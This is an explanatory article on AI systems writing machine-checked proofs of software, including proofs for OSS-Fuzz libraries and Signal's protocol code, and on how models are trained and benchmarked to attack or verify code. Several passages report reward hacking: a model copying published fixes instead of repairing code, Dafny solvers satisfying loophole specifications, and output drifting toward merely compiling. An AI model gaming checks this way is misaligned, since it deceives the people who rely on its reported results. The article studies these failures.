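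The limits on memory and file size matter less than they might seem to. The theorem does not cover a bug that requires a 4 GB file, but few programs accept files that large from strangers. It does cover small files that make a program do a lot of work, such as an image whose header claims a width of a billion pixels. The fixed memory budget needs more care, because a well-written program exits normally when it cannot get the memory it wants. If the budget were very small, many programs would do that for most large inputs, and the theorem would be easy to prove because the interesting code never ran. The image decoder's bug needed more than 2 GB of memory, which suggests that the budget was generous at least there.

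### How outsiders can check the work

Nearly everything known about the project comes from Anthropic. The 239 entry points are the ones where the proofs succeeded, not a random sample of OSS-Fuzz, which covers more than 1,000 projects. They therefore don't show how often Claude would succeed on a library that someone else picked.

Outsiders can still check much more here than in the Firefox exploit test. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic invited independent verification and is publishing proofs for the programs that needed no changes, specifications for those it could not prove, and trusted components that had not been public before. Anyone with enough computing power can check the published proofs themselves with Rocq. EconoTimes does not mention proofs for the programs that Claude had to patch. Publishing those too early could point attackers to the flaws.

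Rerunning Rocq would be easy, but it would be more useful to run the same files on real RISC-V machines, compare each step with the model, and look for Linux system calls that the model handles incorrectly. Someone should also read the specifications and measure how many inputs get past the first few lines of each harness. Both checks are ordinary engineering and would take much less work than reviewing the proofs.

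An experiment on another AI-proved program shows where such a search is likely to succeed. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib, a compression library, that had been proved correct in Lean. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, and a bug in an unproved part of the library. Neither bug contradicts the proof. Anthropic's method would cover whatever part of the runtime the test reaches, because its theorem is about a whole statically linked file, which contains its own runtime. But a bug like the second could occur just as easily with Claude's proofs, since they leave out any code that no harness calls.

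Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor, is optimistic about the field in general. He told Metz that verifying software on this scale was not possible before, and compared it to the recent proofs of famous conjectures. He also co-founded &Truth, a start-up that plans to do in hours or days what takes human experts years, so he, like Anthropic, gains if customers share his optimism. The companies in Metz's article mostly rely on Lean, while Claude used Rocq here. Claude's proofs therefore don't depend on Lean's runtime or libraries, and a bug in one proof assistant would not invalidate results from the other.

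### Proofs that go beyond crashes

Anthropic also tried to prove stronger properties on a smaller scale. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the public document that defines the zlib format. A program that never crashes but returns the wrong data would not conform. RFC 1950 requires, for example, that the first two bytes of a file, read as one number, are a multiple of 31, and that the file ends with a checksum of the original data.

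Somebody still has to translate the document's English into Rocq, and any mistake in the translation would end up in the theorem. But file formats are a favourable case because their standards are short and precise, many independent programs already follow them, and one formal version would serve for every implementation. OpenNET also reports that Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and worked on it with Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs. Writing new code and its proof together lets the AI choose code that is easy to prove, whereas the code of the 123 libraries already existed. Neither approach settles what to prove about a program meant to keep secrets, such as a messaging app, because no file format or fuzz test defines what an eavesdropper must not learn.

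## AlphaProof Code: proving Signal's protocol code

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs of security properties for Signal, a messaging app whose encryption protocol WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. These properties specify what an eavesdropper must not learn. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents that in four weeks wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean about libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation. DeepMind claims that nobody had previously connected guarantees of this kind to the unmodified code of a widely used protocol.

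### What Signal has to guarantee

Two people who want to exchange encrypted messages need a secret that only they know. Signal's handshake, PQXDH, lets Alice set one up with Bob even while his phone is off, because the phone has already uploaded public keys to a server. The handshake combines a conventional key exchange with one meant to resist quantum computers, since an attacker could record messages now and decrypt them later with a quantum computer.

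The two phones then keep changing their keys, using a mechanism called the Triple Ratchet. In a simplified version, each phone holds a chain key C₁ and computes

    message key:     M₁ = G(C₁)
    next chain key:  C₂ = F(C₁)

where F and G are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The phone uses M₁ for one message, deletes M₁ and C₁, and continues from C₂. Suppose a thief copies the phone's memory when it holds C₅. He can compute M₅, M₆ and every later key in the chain. But M₄ depends on C₄, and to get C₄ he would have to reverse F. This protection of past messages is called forward secrecy.

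To protect future messages, the phones regularly agree on a fresh secret and mix it into the chain. A thief who has lost access to the phone by then does not know the new secret, so he cannot compute the keys that follow. Cryptographers call this post-compromise security. Libnanews' *Signal* notes that this does not protect against an attacker who keeps access to the phone, since he can copy each new secret too.

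### Why crash freedom is not enough

A version of libsignal that sent every message unencrypted or failed to delete old keys could still run without crashing, and it could satisfy theorems like the ones Claude proved for the 123 libraries. Fuzzing would not help much in finding these flaws either, because a single run can show a crash but usually cannot show that an attacker learned something.

Cryptographers therefore define confidentiality with a game. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, the system encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which it was. A blind guess is right half the time. The protocol passes if, for every attacker with realistic computing power,

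    | chance of a correct guess − 1/2 | ≤ ε

where ε is tiny. For forward secrecy, the attacker also gets the keys that are on the phone after the message has gone.

Nobody knows how to prove such a statement outright, because it depends on some mathematical problems being hard, which mathematicians have not proved. So a computational proof, the more realistic of the two kinds the team used, assumes that building blocks such as the key exchange are secure and shows that anyone who could win the game could also break one of them. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that these proofs cover confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, all against attackers with conventional computers.

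Against a future quantum attacker, the team proved only that the handshake stays secret, using a symbolic proof. Symbolic proofs treat encryption as a locked box that opens only with the right key. This makes them simpler, but they leave out probabilities and attacks on the underlying mathematics. The evidence about quantum computers is therefore weaker as well as narrower. The PQXDH handshake itself is also limited against quantum attackers because, as Libnanews notes, it still relies on a conventional assumption to establish who the two parties are.

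### From the protocol to Arm instructions

Chaudhuri and colleagues proved their theorems about compiled code for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set. This code is closer to what phones run than the RISC-V files in Claude's proofs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that just over 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the reasoning about the protocol. The other 5.3 million, about four fifths of the total, connect the protocol to the instructions.

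The compiled file was a small command-line program, linked to libsignal, that sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages. It is not the code on anyone's phone, although ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) relays DeepMind's claim that the proofs reach the exact code running on devices. The proofs leave out key generation, group chats and the rest of the app. Tom's Hardware notes that a proof like this probably would not catch code added to the app to copy messages before they are encrypted.

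Leaving out key generation matters because keys are a common point of failure. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes how a change the Debian project made to its copy of OpenSSL made keys guessable. If Signal's key generation had a similar flaw, an attacker could work out the keys and read the messages even though every DeepMind theorem would still be true.

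According to Libnanews, the proofs also assume that the low-level cryptographic components are correct. An arithmetic mistake in one of them could therefore go unnoticed. Other researchers have verified some of this code separately. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* presents CryptoProver, an AI system that verified curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses, without changing its executable code. But CryptoProver's proofs are about Rust source code and DeepMind's are about Arm instructions, so they do not combine into one theorem covering all the code.

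### Who wrote, proved and checked what

The team first chose what to verify and wrote instructions for the agents. Agents then drafted Lean definitions of what each Arm instruction does, how memory and system calls work, and how a Linux process behaves. Researchers and models together translated Signal's security goals into Lean. DeepMind says human experts reviewed all of these specifications (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*).

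Agents running on DeepMind's Gemini Carbon model wrote the proofs without supervision. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. Other agents then audited the result and flagged about 1% of the code for people to review.

The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions whose correctness Lean cannot check, three times the length of seL4's C code. If the flagged 1% refers to all the Lean code, that is another 65,000 lines, though the two may overlap. At 200 lines an hour, two people would need the full four weeks to read 65,000 lines. Having AI choose what people read is fairly safe for proofs, since the kernel checks those anyway. It is riskier for definitions, because if the auditing agent failed to flag a wrong rule for an instruction, the kernel would not detect it.

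*Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the number of lines as over six million, but the short summary attached to it gives over three million. The smaller figure may be an earlier count.

### Two old bugs put back

The agents found no new flaws in the parts of Signal they examined. That could mean the code is good or the specifications are too weak to catch flaws. To find out which, the team reintroduced two bugs that Signal had already fixed, each in a separate test version of the code. ETV Bharat reports that the system produced machine-checked proofs that both versions were insecure.

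This is much better evidence than a failed proof attempt would have been, because it shows that the theorems exclude at least two real mistakes. EconoTimes adds that both bugs violated a symbolic security theorem, so the test is weaker evidence about the computational theorems. The team also knew, or could have known, about the bugs when it wrote the specifications. A harder test would be for Signal's own developers to plant a dozen bugs without telling DeepMind what they were.

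Signal was also a favourable choice. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports that the work built on formal verification that the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind the app, had already done. A separate public project, Signal Shot, aims to verify the protocol and its Rust code in Lean. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, runs it with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation. Slides from the Beneficial AI Foundation list attacker models and security properties as part of the project's first stage. If the two teams write their specifications independently, comparing them would be a good way to find mistakes in either.

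### SymCrypt and the route through Rust

Microsoft is also proving cryptographic code in its SymCrypt library, but starts from the Rust source. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that shipped code rarely looks like the clean algorithm in a standard, because programmers optimise it heavily and avoid operations whose timing could reveal a secret.

ML-KEM, a key exchange meant to resist quantum computers, shows the difference. It constantly needs the remainder of a number x after division by 3,329. Division can take longer for some numbers than for others, so programmers often multiply and shift instead:

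    q = x × 20,159 ÷ 2²⁶, rounded down
    r = x − 3,329 × q

This works because 20,159 × 3,329 is 2²⁶ + 447, so 20,159 ÷ 2²⁶ is slightly more than 1 ÷ 3,329. The estimate of x ÷ 3,329 is therefore too high by 447x ÷ (3,329 × 2²⁶). The true value is at least 1 ÷ 3,329 below the next whole number, so rounding down gives the right q as long as 447x is less than 2²⁶, which holds for every x up to 150,131. The code first gives a wrong answer at x = 153,133, where r is −1 instead of 3,328. The specification is a single line, the remainder after division by 3,329. The hard part of the proof is showing that every x that reaches this code is small enough.

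*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), which appears to describe the same Microsoft work, reports how such proofs went in practice. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean. Rust makes this easier because no other code can access a piece of data while one function is allowed to change it. Aeneas can therefore turn a function that overwrites a buffer into a Lean function that takes the old buffer and returns the new one, with no need to prove that nothing else changed.

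AI agents, starting with Claude Opus 4.6, generated about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof, at an average cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. Each line of seL4 took half a person-day to verify, which would cost about $400 at a salary of $200,000, though a kernel is harder to verify. The agents still needed human guidance. Their proofs were longer than human ones, and the team kept them manageable by building Lean automation and writing detailed instructions for the agents. Only 14 proofs exceeded 500 lines, and the longest had 1,100, compared with 630,000 for Claude's proof about cJSON.

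Unlike DeepMind's, the shorter proofs depend on Aeneas translating the Rust correctly and on the compiler preserving its meaning. Proofs about source code also tend to leave out the fastest code. For example, CryptoProver's proof of chacha20, an encryption library, covers the portable version of the code but not the versions many computers would normally run, which use SIMD instructions to process several numbers at once.

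Errors do occur in the unproved parts of verified software. In late 2025 Cryspen, which makes verified cryptographic libraries, had to correct its library libcrux because it computed wrong results on some Arm processors. The mistake was in a hand-written substitute for an instruction that those processors lack, which Cryspen's proofs did not cover. A customer who knew only that libcrux was formally verified would have had no reason to expect the error.

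### Are specifications now the limit?

Chaudhuri and colleagues write that most of their effort, probably meaning the team's own time, went into specifications, and that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove." Google did not disclose the project's cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol*, which summarizes Ars Technica's reporting. On the assumptions used earlier for Claude's proofs, 6.5 million lines would cost about $1,600 to write out once and about $160,000 with a hundredfold allowance for thinking and failed attempts. Nine authors working full time for four weeks would cost about $140,000. The proofs may therefore have accounted for about half of the cost, even if the team spent most of its time on specifications.

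The strongest support comes from tasks in which somebody has already written the specification. VeriContest is a benchmark of Rust programming problems, each with theorems to prove. Its creators had found that the best AI models struggled most with writing proofs. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents have proved every theorem, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The company that ran the agents does not know how well this result will hold for its customers' code, for which it has to write specifications from scratch. CryptoProver also needs people to supply specifications, along with a library of facts it may assume without proof.

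Larger proofs still take a lot of work. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a proof about a just-in-time compiler, a program that turns other code into machine code while it runs. The first version needed 45 lines of Lean for each line of C. After the developers added optimisations, the ratio rose to about 75, with 485,000 lines of Lean for about 6,500 lines of C. Lean FRO describes a proof about the borrow checker of the Move language, the part of its compiler that rejects unsafe uses of memory. The proof took 27 working days with AI help, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. That is four or five times faster, though the estimate is only a guess, and the work still took more than a month.

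The claim therefore holds best for small programs with ready-made specifications, and for teams that can run many agents at once. For those teams, the remaining difficulty is that a theorem can be true and say too little. Take an obvious specification for encryption:

    for every key k and message m:  decrypt(k, encrypt(k, m)) = m

A function that returns the message unchanged satisfies the requirement that decrypting an encrypted message give back the original. The main theorem about the Lean version of zlib, the compression library in which a fuzzer later found a bug, has the same form. It states that decompressing compressed data gives back the original for any input under a gigabyte, which would also be true of a "compressor" that never shortened anything. The real program also passed zlib's test suite, which rules out such a trivial implementation. Benchmarks have the same weakness.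 If a sorting task requires only that the output be in order, an AI can pass by returning an empty list.

One remedy is to prove that the specification excludes bad programs, as DeepMind did with the two old bugs. Someone could do the same for the encryption example by checking whether a function that returns the message unchanged meets the specification, and adding the guessing game if it does. AI can help invent bad programs to test, but a person still has to recognise which programs are bad, which requires knowing what users need.

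Chaudhuri told WIRED that he does not want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to models taking tests they wrote themselves. DeepMind's method still relies heavily on models to draft specifications, which experts then check. That is reasonable while a project produces 26,000 lines to review. If AI-written proofs spread to thousands of programs, there won't be enough experts to read every specification closely, and people will be tempted to let models approve them.

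### Why cryptographic code is an easy case

Writing specifications took most of the team's effort, even though cryptography has better specifications than almost any other kind of software. Cryptographers publish precise algorithms and state in advance what an attacker must not be able to do. But Chaudhuri and colleagues found that writing specifications for real code stress-tested the published literature. Presumably some papers had left out details that working code needs.

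The code itself also suits proof. To avoid leaking secrets through timing, cryptographic programmers avoid decisions that depend on secret data, so the program follows the same path for most inputs. The core of chacha20 performs the same sequence of additions, bit rotations and exclusive-ors on every block. By comparison, a program with just 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has over a million paths. Cryptographic libraries also change slowly, and many applications share them, so one proof can protect a very large number of people. CryptoProver's two libraries probably reach hundreds of millions of users, since Signal alone has an estimated 218 million downloads.

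HPKE, a standard for encrypting to someone's public key, is one of the harder parts to prove. It lets its users choose among several algorithms, and the proof has to work for every permitted combination. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* names this flexibility as the main challenge. Ordinary applications have far more options, and few have a document that says what each combination should do.

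## AlphaProof and hacking agents: what each is rewarded for in training

AI companies improve their models partly by training them on tasks that a computer can mark. How fast a skill improves therefore depends on how reliably a computer can tell success from failure, and this reliability differs a lot between breaking software and defending it.

### Learning from an automatic check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is called the reward signal. One common method has the model attempt each task 16 times, say, and compares the attempts with one another. If four succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt is exactly average and the model learns nothing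 from the task. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis, gives a formula for how often a task is useful. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

    chance that a task teaches something = 1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16

If a model makes 16 independent attempts at a task, each with probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is almost 100% when p is 50%, 15% when p is 1%, and 1.6% when p is 0.1%. Training therefore needs many tasks that the model can sometimes do. It also needs an accurate check, because training strengthens whatever scores well, including mistakes that the check accepts.

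### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system that learned to prove mathematical theorems in Lean. It builds a proof one tactic at a time. A tactic is a short command that changes what remains to be proved. For example, a tactic might reduce the goal n + 8 ≤ 64 to n ≤ 56. A neural network proposes several tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program tries the proposals in Lean, drops those Lean rejects, and mostly explores the promising branches. It can return to any earlier point and try a different tactic.

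AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, and the attempt ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or the computing budget runs out. A five-tactic proof scores −5. If a tactic splits the goal into two parts, only the part with the longer proof counts, so parts that need three and ten tactics lose ten points together, not 13. This encourages AlphaProof to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

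People had written far too few problems in Lean for this kind of training, so DeepMind had a language model translate about a million ordinary maths problems, many times each, into roughly 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong. On 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the final translator was right on the first try 60% of the time. The mistakes did little harm, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a wrong translation. For example, if the translator turns "n² + n is always even" into "n² + n is always divisible by 4", AlphaProof can refute it with n = 1 and get practice at finding counterexamples.

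AlphaProof received each statement with a random instruction to prove or disprove it. DeepMind trained the network on the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted, mixed with steps from human-written proofs, and discarded the failed attempts. A scheduler favoured problems that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others. Translating the problems took about 100,000 chip-days, and the main training took another 80,000 (4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days).

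At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems. It spent two to three days on each, training on easier or related versions of that problem. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached a silver-medal score.

### What hacking agents practise on

In one common check used in training models to hack, the trainers put a random string on a machine where only an intruder could read it, and the model succeeds if it reports the string. Nobody can guess a long random string, so a correct answer shows that the model got hold of it. The Firefox 147 exploit test worked in much the same way. *Mastermind* (2026) lists several test sets of such puzzles, which hackers call capture the flag.

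In the other kind of training, the model has to make a program crash. The Chinese technology company Xiaomi describes this in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its report on a model that anyone can download. For each task, the model gets a program with a known flaw and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. OSS-Fuzz, the Google service behind Claude's 123 libraries, supplies tens of thousands of flaws that people have confirmed. The crash has to come from the described flaw, because there can be dozens of other ways to crash a complex C or C++ program.

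CyberGym, a test set of 1,507 real flaws, deals with this by accepting an input if it crashes the old version of the program but not the patched one. Xiaomi points out that this test rejects correct inputs when the patch was incomplete, and that unrelated changes between the two versions can also affect the result. Xiaomi's own check compares the type of memory error and its location in the code with the original bug report. This takes almost no compute and always gives the same answer.

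Cybersecurity tasks made up 4% of the tasks Xiaomi used in this stage of training, which cost $2.6 million for the larger of its two models. If they cost as much per task as the others, Xiaomi spent about $100,000 teaching that model to reproduce flaws. The company does not report how much this improved the model's hacking.

| | Reproducing a crash | Retrieving a secret | Proving a theorem in Lean |
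|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a check | one run of the program | comparing two strings | usually seconds; under half an hour for 17 million lines |
| False positives | a different flaw causes the crash | the test setup leaks the secret | almost none, for the theorem as stated |
| Partial credit | for milestones on the way | for secrets along the route | for shorter proofs |
| Supply of tasks | tens of thousands of recorded flaws | puzzles and targets that people have to build | 80 million in maths, far fewer about code |
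| Link to real software | real programs, but known flaws | often small, artificial systems | close only if the theorem is about real code |
| Ways to cheat | a crash that does not matter; a published solution | reading the secret from the test's own files | a trivial specification, or one that gives away the answer |

All three checks take little compute compared with the model's own work, since a single attempt in Xiaomi's training ran to more than 100,000 tokens. Proof checking has the fewest false positives, but the attack checks have the advantage of running on the program itself, whereas a proof checker works only from a mathematical description of it.

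Partial credit is useful when complete successes are rare. *Mastermind* scores attempts to reproduce a flaw by the milestones they reach, so a near miss scores higher than a hopeless attempt. But partial credit also gives a model more ways to score without finishing the task. Tan gave a small reward for programs that compiled but did not verify, and the model drifted towards writing code that compiled.

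Cheating is a practical problem on both sides. Xiaomi found that its model sometimes repaired a program by downloading a newer version and copying the published fix. Its engineers cut off network access and removed leftover files that contained solutions. They then had an AI agent look for more ways to cheat, and repeated this until the agent found none. During the final training run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts. A model learning to hack could similarly earn its reward by looking up a published exploit for a known flaw, without learning anything about finding flaws.

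### The case that only attack has a clean check

In the blog essay *The verification asymmetry*, Saghir argues that an attacker needs only one working exploit to show that a flaw exists, while a defender has to show that all threats are gone, "a universal claim nobody can check".

Suppose a model monitoring a company's network reports that an odd login was harmless. If the model is wrong, nobody may find out until stolen data goes on sale months later, so the trainers cannot score the answer when the model gives it. Records of past activity are also incomplete, and attackers may have altered them. Saghir concludes that attack skills could improve faster than defence skills because training for attack provides immediate, unambiguous feedback.

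Other defensive tasks have checks that are easy to run but unreliable. A computer can test a patch by running the known exploit against the new version, along with the program's ordinary tests. That check would accept a patch that blocks only the known exploit.

One remedy is to train an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The attacker's actions are recorded, so the trainers can tell whether the defender noticed them. Saghir thinks this would help a lot, but the defender would learn to recognise only attacks its opponent can produce. A simulated company also lacks much of what happens in a real one. The trainers would have to check whether the attacking model knows every attack, which is as hard as checking whether the defence is complete.

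Defenders can also benefit directly from better attack training by running attacking models on their own code, as Mozilla did with Firefox. But each search shows only the flaws it found, so others may remain.

### Proof as the defender's clean check

Saghir's argument overlooks that a proof can establish a universal claim and is itself a single object that a computer can check. For the chat function, the claim and the two ways of settling it are

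    claim:       for every length n, the function writes only inside the buffer
    refutation:  one n for which it does not
    proof:       one chain of steps that Lean's kernel accepts

The attacker earns a reward for submitting n = 65,528 against the original version, and the defender earns one for proving that n + 8 ≤ 64 in the corrected version. Both results can be checked quickly and definitively. AlphaProof's method of randomly choosing whether to prove or disprove each statement would work here too, because disproving the bound exposes a memory bug.

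This reply works for code that somebody has specified, but it doesn't help with judging whether an unusual login is malicious. Even for code, the checker verifies only the proof, not the specification. Tan's experiments show what can happen when a model trains against the checker with poor specifications.

Tan trained small open models to write programs in Dafny, a language in which programmers write the specification alongside the code and a verifier automatically checks the code against it. The training tasks were programming puzzles translated into Dafny. On puzzles not used in training, the model's average score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan then read a sample of the solutions. One puzzle asked how to pack cowbells into boxes, but its specification required only that the answer be zero or more, so the model always returned zero. Another asked for the area left over on a farm, and the model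 called a helper function mentioned in the specification that already calculated it. The verifier was right to accept both programs because they met their specifications.

Tan looked at only a handful of solutions at each stage, so nobody knows how much of the 58.1% was genuine. To remove bad tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 grade a larger collection of 2,334 for difficulty and for how well the specifications matched the puzzles, and only 1,149 passed. With these, the score on unseen tasks rose from 0.3% to 24.7%, then fell to 9.7% by the end of training. Removing the bad specifications made the check more reliable, but it also left fewer tasks at which the model sometimes succeeded.

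A larger model that could see the verifier's error messages and try up to four times did better, solving 31.1% of the unseen tasks after training, up from 5.4% before. But it hardly learned to use the messages. In a log of 320 attempts on unseen tasks, it succeeded 87 times on the first try and only three times after a failure. It often responded to an error by deleting most of its code.

Models like these are far weaker than the ones that wrote the proofs for libsignal, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do. Loopholes in specifications are probably a problem with any model, since a stronger one should find them sooner. Trainers can catch some loopholes in advance by testing each specification on known bad programs, as DeepMind did for Signal.

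Attackers have a similar problem in training, where a model may learn to produce crashes that nobody could exploit. But outside training, an attacker finds out quickly because the attack fails. A company with a weak specification may not discover what the specification left out until someone breaks in, because its proof still passes the checker after every update.

### Why code is harder than mathematics

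Metz reports that training AI to verify code is significantly harder than training it for mathematics, partly because software is messier. The tools don't explain the difference, since Lean was itself built to verify software. Hindustan Times notes that Microsoft developed it for that purpose in the early 2010s and mathematicians adopted it later.

One difficulty is that there are far fewer verification problems to train on than maths problems. DeepMind could draw on a million existing maths problems, and even the mistranslated ones were useful, because AlphaProof only had to prove or refute whatever statement it received. Tan's models had to write the program as well as the proof, so a mistranslated problem did harm by rewarding programs that did the wrong thing. If a model receives finished code and only has to prove or refute a statement about it, mistranslated statements should do as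 little harm as they did in AlphaProof's training. The proofs for the 123 libraries were of this kind.

Hubert and colleagues caution that their competition problems all draw on a fixed library of mathematical concepts. Every program has its own definitions, so a prover has to learn a small new theory each time. It also has to invent invariants, which a maths problem may not need. In one of Tan's tasks, a loop finds the largest number in a list. The model succeeded on its fourth try by splitting the invariant into two facts: the current candidate is among the numbers read so far, and none of them is larger. For a real program, the invariant may have to describe a half-built data structure and everything else in memory.

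Whole projects are even harder to verify, because a proof has to use facts from many files. Tan built a test from the work of verifying curve25519-dalek, the cryptographic library that Signal uses, and the system tested on it did poorly. That may have been a limit of the system, since CryptoProver did verify the library.

The supply of proof tasks could grow quickly. Claude's library project showed that a fuzz test can be converted into a theorem automatically, so the OSS-Fuzz records that Xiaomi uses to train hacking could also be used to train proving. The model should be able to refute the theorem for the version of a program before a fix, and may be able to prove it for the version after. But cJSON alone needed about 630,000 lines of proof, so a model would almost never complete such a task in one attempt and would learn little from trying. The trainers would have to reward progress on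 smaller parts. Because of the limits of the fuzz tests, the model would also practise proving little besides crash freedom.

### What the Fermat and Riemann proofs add

In August 2026, Claude wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but it was 129 pages long and used much mathematics that nobody had written in Lean. A community project to write the proof in Lean began in 2024, and mathematicians expected it to take years. Anthropic reports that Claude needed 11 days and wrote 13 million lines.

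Dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped coordinating effectively. Anthropic then switched to a platform that mapped all the theorems and their dependencies, and each agent used the map to choose what to prove next. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes suggested priorities. Before starting on an intermediate statement, the agents usually had others check that it was true, which caught several false ones. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems. On the fifth morning, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part, but they finished it that evening.

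The run produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 460 for each line of the finished proof. At $25 per million tokens, that would cost $150,000. At 460 tokens per line, the 180 million lines for the 123 libraries would have cost about $2 million, less than half the $4.5 million estimate based on a hundredfold allowance for thinking and failed attempts. Neither figure includes the text the model had to read.

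Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, the Riemann Hypothesis had no existing proof to follow. In August, Claude tried to prove it and failed, as Anthropic acknowledged, but improved a bound on a closely related question from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as saying that it did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof. About three months later, Levent Alpöge announced a proof. It may use other techniques, so it does not show that the company was wrong, but few people would have expected a proof so soon.

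*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors, and that a separately written checker went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two tools compared the theorem with the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and that experts had already examined that statement. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. According to Mint (2026), Alpöge has not yet mastered all the mathematics around the proof.

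Both proofs show that AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs of more than ten million lines and keep tens of thousands of intermediate results consistent. Size alone is therefore no longer a good reason to think a software proof is out of reach. The two proofs also show that people can rely on a proof nobody fully understands, as long as they understand what it proves.

But the second condition is much easier to meet in mathematics. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and has meant the same thing for over 350 years, while DeepMind's proofs about Signal rest on some 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions. A theorem also needs no model of a processor or of Linux, and it doesn't change with new software releases. Anthropic says that most of the Fermat proof is not in a form that Mathlib would accept. That matters little for a result that will never change,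 but could matter a lot for code that people have to maintain. Both results are successes that Anthropic chose to publish, so they don't show how often such attempts fail.

### How fast each skill is likely to improve

If Saghir is right that skills improve fastest when their results can be checked cleanly, attacking and proving should both improve faster than the rest of defence. But neither skill comes only from training on its own tasks. The model behind the Fermat proof was a general-purpose research model, unlike AlphaProof, which DeepMind trained specifically for Lean. Tan repeats a claim that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills also came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, without explicit security training. If so, both skills will rise with general ability, and differences between the reward signals will matter less than Saghir expects.

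The evidence suggests that models will steadily improve at attacking almost any software, since they need only the program to practise on. Every flaw that defenders confirm and record also adds to the supply of training tasks. But these tasks teach models to reproduce known flaws, mostly memory errors, which is easier than finding new ones.

AI theorem proving has recently improved faster than people predicted, from three Olympiad problems in 2024 to the Riemann Hypothesis in 2026. Different systems produced these results on very different problems, so we can't infer a rate of progress from them. Both results are also in mathematics. Similar speed is plausible for software where a specification already exists, as it does for crash freedom and published standards. Elsewhere, progress will depend on how quickly people can write specifications worth proving. Because a failed proof often points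 to an input that triggers a bug, better provers will also help both attackers and defenders find bugs.

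## CyberGym, vericoding and a logic-bug test: scores on both sides since 2024

Researchers can use benchmarks to measure how often models fail, which published successes like the Fermat proof don't show, by running one model after another on the same tasks. Scores on attack and proof benchmarks have both risen quickly since 2024. But no benchmark yet gives an attacker and a prover the same software, and the two sides measure success so differently that their percentages can't be compared directly.

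### Finding and reproducing flaws

In CyberGym, an agent receives the source code of a real program from before a fix, with a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The agent can run the program, see the result and try again. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) takes its 1,507 flaws from OSS-Fuzz's records of 188 projects. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions from the developers' notes on each fix, so the agent usually knows the type of flaw and roughly where it is. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report, according to an earlier study cited by Wang and colleagues.

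A CyberGym score measures how well an agent reproduces known flaws, which is easier than finding unknown ones. In a harder setting, where agents get no description of the flaw, they searched 431 projects and found 25 previously unknown flaws. In an easier setting, the agent sees the patch as well as the description, as an attacker would during the patch gap.

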